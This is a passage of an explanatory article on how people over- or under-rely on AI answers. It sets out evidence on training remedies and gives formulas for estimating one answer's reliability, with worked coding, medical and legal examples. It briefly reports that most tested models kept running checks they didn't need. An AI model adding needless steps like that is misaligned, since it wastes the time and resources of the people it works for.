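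In a trial that measured only wrong suggestions, the text would have seemed useless, when it was actually harmful. Trials that measure attitudes can be misleading too. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, randomly assigned Australian adults to see an animation, a set of images or neither, and analysed the answers of 592. Both the animation and the images made people less willing to ask ChatGPT risky health questions, without changing their willingness to ask safer ones. This may reflect better judgement, though the trial didn't test whether people ended up with better answers.

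Practice looks more promising than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15. Seventy-six attended a two-hour workshop in which they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt. Two days later, all the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the model needed.

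| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the incomplete prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who attended the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct. Only pupils who had not attended did worse when they replaced a complete prompt with one of their own. Telling people to write their own prompts without training them could therefore lower their results.

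Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable and didn't measure the pupils' ability in science beforehand. Slightly stronger classes could account for the one-point difference in scores, but are less likely to explain why pupils asked follow-up questions twice as often. The researchers tested pupils only two days after the workshop, so the habit may not have lasted.

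Regular use of an AI isn't a substitute for training. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news headlines and their pictures were real, partly in discussion with an AI. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average during the assisted sessions, but by the fourth week their unassisted accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

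The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they help people follow right answers and reject wrong ones. The evidence for the first is much stronger than for the others, and the order in the middle is debatable because the studies measured different things.

| Remedy | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance | Evidence | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations matched to trust | Fell when trust was high | Fell when trust was low | Moderate: several randomised experiments, but small groups and only one test with an LLM | A product, or a user who asks for reasons for or against |
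| Practice in prompting and judging replies | Judgement of replies improved | Not reported separately | Weak to moderate: one study that assigned whole classes | A user, preferably with a teacher |
| Fact-checking button | Belief in false claims fell among people who clicked | Not tested | Moderate for false claims, none for true ones | A product, though a user can check elsewhere |
| Disclaimer | Fell on logic problems, unclear elsewhere | No measurable change | Weak: one significant result among many comparisons, and a warning icon had no effect | A product |
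| Lessons on a model's weak subjects | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Weak: 20 people and no comparison group | Someone who has tested the model |
| Answering first, pauses and forced questions | Fell in 2021 and with pauses at high trust, but not measurably with questions | Little evidence of improvement | Mixed | A user |
| Highlighting and implicit answers | Fell in some tests | Rose in some tests | Good evidence of less reliance, little of better judgement | A product |
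| Text about AI's limits, or calls for scepticism | Text had no measurable effect | Rose with the text | Randomised evidence against the text | A user |

Telling people whether they were right, combined with payment, improved both numbers in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but few everyday questions come with a correct answer to check against. Confidence scores help only if they match the model's accuracy.

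Users can apply this evidence with existing products by asking for counterarguments when an answer seems obviously right, asking for reasons when it seems obviously wrong, and practising on questions whose answers they can check. Such practice provides feedback that most conversations with a model lack. Answering a question before seeing the model's reply is worth the time mainly when the user knows enough to have a useful first answer. Someone who would only be guessing gains little from the comparison and may do better to look for a reliable source.

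## How can a user estimate the reliability of one answer?

A user deciding whether to look something up needs a rough idea of how likely the model's answer is to be wrong and how much a check would help. They can start with a base rate of errors on similar questions, adjust it for signals such as citations, account for their own check of the answer, and then weigh the effort of checking further against the harm a mistake would do. The estimate describes how often answers of the same kind are wrong, since any single answer is either right or wrong.

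### Start with a base rate

The base rate can come from a benchmark or from the user's own records. Most published figures assume that the question contained every relevant fact. If the prompt may have left one out, the user can average over the two possibilities:

p = (1 − m) × a + m × b

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is right, *m* is the chance that the prompt leaves out something important, *a* is the model's accuracy when it has all the important facts and *b* is its accuracy when some are missing. If *a* is 90%, *b* is 60% and *m* is one in three, *p* is 80%.

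In *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 students read about a civil case and then described it from memory to a legal assistant. Law students included 86.6% of the key details and the other students 68.1%, although their messages were almost as long. When the researchers gave three models incomplete descriptions, the models explicitly pointed out the gap only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time.

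In a larger test with 432 Chinese court cases, models were 23.84% worse, in relative terms, at predicting verdicts when the consultations were incomplete, even though they could ask questions first. A drop of that size would reduce a base rate of 80% correct answers to about 61%. Verdicts depend unusually heavily on details, so the drop should be smaller for many questions.

### Update on signals

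The next step is easier with *odds*, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has odds of 4 to 1. The user multiplies the odds by a factor for each signal, which statisticians call a *likelihood ratio*:

new odds = old odds × (how often right answers have the signal / how often wrong answers have it)

The skin disease questions that Chanda and colleagues gave to physicians provide such factors for citations. These counts follow from their published percentages:

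| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation supports the answer | 143 | 11 |
| No citation supports it | 25 | 13 |
| Total | 168 | 24 |

A supporting citation accompanied 85% of the right answers (143 of 168) and 46% of the wrong ones (11 of 24). The presence of one therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 1.9, and its absence multiplies them by about 0.27. If an answer starts with an 80% chance of being right, that chance rises to 88% with a supporting citation and falls to 52% without one.

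These factors are rough even for CORA, because it gave only 24 wrong answers. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 1.2 to 2.9 for a supporting citation and from 0.16 to 0.46 for the lack of one. The factors also depend on who judges the citation (here, physicians who had read the passages). For a user who sees only that there is a link, the factor may be close to 1, because wrong answers come with links too.

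A second model's agreement is another sign that an answer is right. In a test of legal citations, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) accepted a model's answer only when a second, much cheaper model agreed. This halved the number of wrong citations and kept nearly all the right ones, so agreement roughly doubled the odds that an answer was right.

Multiplying several factors is safe only if the signals are unrelated. The two invented models from the third section are each right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, agreement multiplies the odds by 4 and, together with a supporting citation, would raise an 80% chance of being right to about 97%. If the models tend to fail together, agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, and the chance rises to 92%. To combine the signals correctly, the user would need to know how often the second model agrees among answers that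 already have a supporting citation. Hardly anyone knows this, so relying mostly on the strongest signal is safer.

### Allow for the check

Suppose the user checks each answer and accepts the ones that pass. Let *d* be the share of wrong answers the check catches, and *f* the share of right answers it wrongly rejects. Then:

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p)(1 − d) / [(1 − p)(1 − d) + p(1 − f)]

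If *p* is 90%, 1,000 answers include 100 wrong ones. A check that catches 60% of wrong answers (*d*) and rejects 10% of right ones (*f*) lets through 40 wrong answers and 810 right ones, so 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong. If *d* is only 20%, 80 wrong answers get through and the error rate is 9.0%, barely below the original 10%. If *d* equals *f*, the error rate stays at 10%.

The stronger check also rejects 150 answers, 90 of which are right. A failed check is therefore a reason to look further rather than to assume the answer is wrong.

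Two studies measured *d* and *f* in people. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience reviewed an AI's ratings of educational videos, after the researchers had changed some of the ratings. The reviewers disagreed with 44% of the false ratings (*d*) and 10% of the sound ones (*f*). They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. But noticing an error seldom led them to change their own rating. They revised it 21% of the time when the AI's rating was false and 17% when it was sound, so the *d* that matters in practice may be much lower than 44%.

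In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people an AI's moral judgement of a pictured scene, along with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The table applies the formula to both studies, assuming that 90% of answers are right.

| Kind of error | Caught (*d*) | Sound answers rejected (*f*) | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
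| False ratings of videos | 44% | 10% | 6.5% |
| Reasoning with a step missing | 39.4% | 15.5% | 7.4% |
| Reasoning with an invented detail | 66.3% | 15.5% | 4.2% |
| Reasoning that contradicts itself | 69.0% | 15.5% | 3.9% |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to catch and the most common in the models' unedited reasoning. People caught fewer errors when the wording was confident. Everyone in the study was asked directly about errors, so casual readers probably catch fewer.

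A user can combine checks. If two independent checks each have a *d* of 60% and an *f* of 10%, and the user accepts only answers that pass both, 2.1% of the accepted answers are wrong. But the user now rejects 171 of the 900 right answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proves bounds with the same trade-off. It also finds that several small checks can do better than one check of a whole claim, if each small check is easy enough to do reliably.

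### Decide whether checking is worth it

Let *C* be the cost of the check, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer instead of rejecting it, and *R* the loss from rejecting a right one. Checking pays when:

(1 − p) × d × L > C + p × f × R

Suppose a check takes five minutes, a mistake would waste two hours, and rejecting a correct answer wastes ten minutes. With *p* at 90% and *f* at 10%, the right side is 5.9 minutes. A check that catches 60% of errors is worth doing because it saves 7.2 minutes on average, but one that catches 20% saves only 2.4 minutes and isn't worth doing.

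Guo and colleagues treat reliance as a decision of this kind. They score people by lost payoff rather than by number of mistakes, so someone who relies on a model too often loses little when the two are about equally likely to be right. In the law school problems from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, they found that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but nearly all of the lost payoff came from following it on the wrong questions. These participants needed better ways to tell which answers to trust, and a better base rate would have helped them very little.

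A check is also worthless if no result would change what the user does. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested whether models know when to check a partner's work. Skipping the check was the best choice in 32 of 74 scenarios. Six of the seven models kept running checks they didn't need.

Checking an answer often costs more than getting it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) had AI agents fact-check false articles written by models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the checking cost 13 times as much as the writing, though still only 18 cents. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how that 18 cents compares with the user's loss from a mistake.

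### A programmer with a test suite

A programmer can check an AI agent's bug fix by running the project's tests, but a fix that passes can still be wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. About one in five of the fixes that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. In one case, the original test tried only text passwords, so 25 fixes passed that would fail on a password stored as a number.

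The top agent's score fell from 78.8% on the original tests to 62.2% on the stronger ones. If the stronger tests are correct, 37.8 of every 100 fixes were wrong, and 16.6 of those passed the original tests. That makes *d* about 56%, assuming that every fix that failed the original tests was wrong (*f* = 0). Of the fixes that passed the original tests, 21% were wrong.

The programmer could have a model write the tests instead. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests on 82,579 fixes already known to be correct or incorrect. The next table assumes that the tests would do as well on the fixes from Yu and colleagues' study, although the two studies used different problems.

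| Tests | Wrong fixes rejected | Right fixes not accepted | Accepted, of 100 fixes | Accepted fixes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own | 56% | 0% (assumed) | 79 | 21% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 24% | 57 | 17% |
| Written by GPT-5.6-sol | 89% | 50% | 36 | 12% |

GPT-5.6-sol's tests leave the fewest errors but also reject half of the correct fixes. One test rejected a correct fix because it required an error message that nobody had asked for. A model that tests its own code may also do worse than the results in the table, because its code and tests can contain the same misunderstanding.

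Suppose that a fix has passed the project's own tests and that a 20-minute review would catch half of the remaining errors without rejecting any correct fixes. If a bug that reaches users wastes five hours, the review saves about 32 minutes on average, which is more than the time it takes. If the bug wastes only one hour, the review saves about six minutes and isn't worthwhile.

The share of accepted fixes that are wrong depends heavily on the tests and the agent. On programming contest problems, whose tests are designed to catch wrong solutions, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found only four wrong fixes among 216 that had passed. If a newer agent got 90% of its fixes right, even tests that caught 56% of wrong fixes (*d* = 56%) would leave fewer than 5% of the accepted ones wrong.

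### A person with a sore calf

Someone asks a chatbot about a sore calf, and it replies that it's probably a pulled muscle and doesn't need urgent care. The person took a long flight two days ago, which makes a blood clot more likely, but didn't mention it.

All the inputs here are assumptions. The model judges the urgency correctly 90% of the time when it has all the facts and 60% of the time when an important one is missing. The chance that one is missing is 50%, which is close to the share in the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, where 16 of the first messages were incomplete. The reply cites a hospital's website, which seems to support it. A lay reader is a poorer judge of that support than a physician, so the citation multiplies the odds by 1.3 instead of 1.9. For the person's own sense of whether the advice is sensible, *d* is 20% and *f* is 10%.

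| | First message | Same question with all the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right, from the base rate | 75% | 90% |
| After the citation | 80% | 92% |
| Chance that the answer is wrong if the person accepts it | 19% | 7% |

Adding the facts reduces the risk far more than the citation and the person's own check do. The person may not know that the flight matters, so they should at least list recent events, illnesses and medicines.

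Suppose a call to a nurse takes 30 minutes and would catch 80% of the errors without causing new ones. After the first message, the call is worth making if a mistake would do more harm than losing about three and a half hours. Once the chatbot has all the facts, the threshold rises to about nine hours. An untreated clot can kill, so the person should call in both cases without spending time on a more precise estimate. If they also became suddenly short of breath, they would need emergency care whatever the chatbot had told them.

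### A non-lawyer with a question about a statute

In the United States, whether someone can keep their unemployment benefits while starting a business depends on the state. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested three research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment law. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly, Lexis+ AI 64%, and STARA, a specialised research system, 83%.

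The answer key came from lawyers at the US Department of Labor and contained mistakes. STARA's measured accuracy rose to 92% after the researchers corrected the key. For example, the department's list of states that let people start a business while on benefits had missed Maryland. Someone in Maryland who checked a correct "yes" against that list would have rejected it, so even a careful check can produce an *f* above zero.

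In this example, the person's chatbot is right 80% of the time when it has all the facts and 61% of the time when some are left out, as in Zhang and colleagues' test. A second model gives the same answer, which doubles the odds that the answer is right. The person then reads the statute, with an assumed *d* of 50% and *f* of 10%. The last column shows the results for a law that the model handles poorly.

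| | Facts missing | All the facts | All the facts, but a law the model knows badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right, from the base rate | 61% | 80% | 30% |
| After a second model agrees | 76% | 89% | 46% |
| Chance that the answer is wrong if the person accepts it | 15% | 6% | 39% |

A base rate of 30% is realistic for some laws. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), three models named the right article of the European Union's data protection law 94% to 100% of the time, but only 6.5% to 40% of the time for Saudi Arabia's. A user who applied the European figure to a Saudi question would greatly overestimate the answer's reliability, and neither the second model nor a quick reading would compensate for that error.

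Reliability also depends on the model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that 90.3% of GPT-5.4's citations of Colombian law were correct, compared with 23.1% for the weakest of 15 models. Across all the models, 45.2% of citations were to a real provision that didn't support the claim, and only 1.6% were to one that didn't exist. A user who checked only whether the provision existed would therefore catch about 3% of the bad citations.

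Suppose a lawyer charges $200 and would catch 90% of errors. If the person's question left out facts, the fee is worth paying when a mistake would cost more than about $1,500. If the question included all the facts, that threshold rises to about $3,400. A person with $2,000 of benefits at stake could therefore avoid the fee by including all the facts, but at $5,000 the lawyer is worth paying either way.

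### A log of 30 answers

The cases above rely on borrowed or assumed numbers, but a user who often asks the same kind of question can measure their own. For each answer they check, they write down whether they would accept it, then look it up in a reliable source and record whether it was correct. They have to choose which answers to check by a fixed rule, such as every third one. Someone who checks only suspicious answers will underestimate the model's accuracy and never find the errors in answers that looked right to them.

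Here is an invented log, with 95% intervals calculated by the Wilson method, which suits small samples:

| | In the log | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right (*p*) | 27 of 30 answers | 90% | 74% to 97% |
| User catches an error (*d*) | 2 of 3 wrong answers | 67% | 21% to 94% |
| User rejects a right answer (*f*) | 3 of 27 right answers | 11% | 4% to 28% |

Thirty answers are enough to distinguish a good model from a poor one, but not from an excellent one. Even 30 right answers out of 30 would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. If 108 of 120 answers were right, the interval for *p* would narrow to 83–94%.

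With only three wrong answers, the log contains almost no information about *d*. At this error rate, the user would need about 300 answers to collect 30 wrong ones. It would be quicker for a friend to take 30 answers from a textbook and replace 15 with plausible wrong ones, which the user then tries to spot. If the user caught nine, the estimate of *d* would be 60%, with an interval from 36% to 80%. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own, and Dong and colleagues' results suggest that the size of an error makes a large difference.

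A log applies to one model and one kind of question. After a major update, the old estimate of *p* is only a starting point. The estimate of *d* should stay useful for longer because *d* depends mostly on the user, although a better model's remaining errors may be harder to catch.

### Tools that predict errors

Software that estimated the risk for each question would save users much of this work. Several research teams have built such tools, mainly for researchers and for companies that route questions between models.

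*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced ADeLe, a method that rates how much a question requires abilities such as reasoning and specialist knowledge. A simple classifier uses 19 of these ratings to predict whether a given model will answer correctly. It did well on the kinds of questions it had trained on. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the ratings also help explain why a model fails.

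Other tools use the activity inside a model before it answers to predict whether it will succeed. This works less well as models reason for longer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), more reasoning raised a model's accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the tool's score for telling successes from failures fell from 78% to 64%, where 50% is chance. Companies usually hide this activity in their best models, but *LLM Router* (2026) found that the activity inside an open model can predict whether a closed model will succeed.

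A third approach is to compare the finished answer with evidence. *TRIAGE* (2026) reports 92% discrimination on 600 questions, but the test conditions inflated this figure. The models had mostly answered without seeing the evidence, and 73% of their answers were wrong, many of them plainly inconsistent with the evidence. When the evidence was fully corrupted, discrimination fell to 76%.

A flag on an answer is also less likely to be correct when errors are rare, as *HALLMARK* (2026) points out about software that checks citations. Suppose a tool flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 90% of its flags are correct, but if 5% of answers are wrong, only 32% of its flags are correct. The tool can still be useful, because the user can check the flagged answers and skip most of the rest.

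In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), one way of displaying a model's uncertainty led people to check wrong answers more than right ones. With this display, they averaged 0.34 web searches when the answer was wrong and 0.16 when it was right. Without any display of uncertainty, they checked right and wrong answers about equally often.

Users of ordinary chat products can get a rough estimate by asking the model, after it answers, for the probability that its answer is right. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) found that models can predict their failures to some extent this way. Users should first check the model's percentages against a log of which past answers were right, because some models' stated confidence predicts correctness no better than their average accuracy does.

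### Will anyone calculate this?

Hardly anyone will work out the odds that a chatbot's answer is right before acting on it, and many people don't check at all. In the Reddit posts that *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed, people who described acting on legal advice from AI had mostly not verified it. By contrast, many of the 1,503 Americans surveyed in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) said that they check AI output, for example against other websites. But people may well report more checking than they do.

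Some users already follow rules similar to the formulas. A participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) was more likely to verify an answer when an error could do more harm, when they were less able to judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when it seemed more illogical. The first two rules are sound because they correspond to a high *L* and to a low *d* for an unaided check. The third misses wrong answers that sound logical.

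The formulas and cases support a few rules that need no arithmetic at the time:

| Rule | Reason | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Add the missing facts before judging the answer | This cut the risk from 19% to 7% in the calf example | The user may not know which facts matter |
| Worry more about a missing source than a supporting source reassures you | CORA's factors were 0.27 and 1.9 | Some true answers have no accessible source |
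| Don't count a quick read as a check | A *d* of 20% reduces a 10% error rate only to 9% | An expert may spot a serious error at a glance |
| Check if a mistake would cost more than about 20 times as much as the check | With a *p* of 90%, a *d* of 60% and no false alarms, the threshold is about 17 times | With a *p* of 99%, the threshold is about 170 times, and with a *p* of 50% it is about three |

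The last rule is the most useful and the easiest to misapply, because it assumes a base rate. Someone who has only seen the model do well on familiar subjects may assume a base rate of 90% for an obscure statute, when the true rate could be 30%. People also misapply simpler rules, as Stringham and colleagues found when they gave lessons on a model's weak subjects. A user who can't tell which base rate applies should assume a low one and look for a source they can read themselves.
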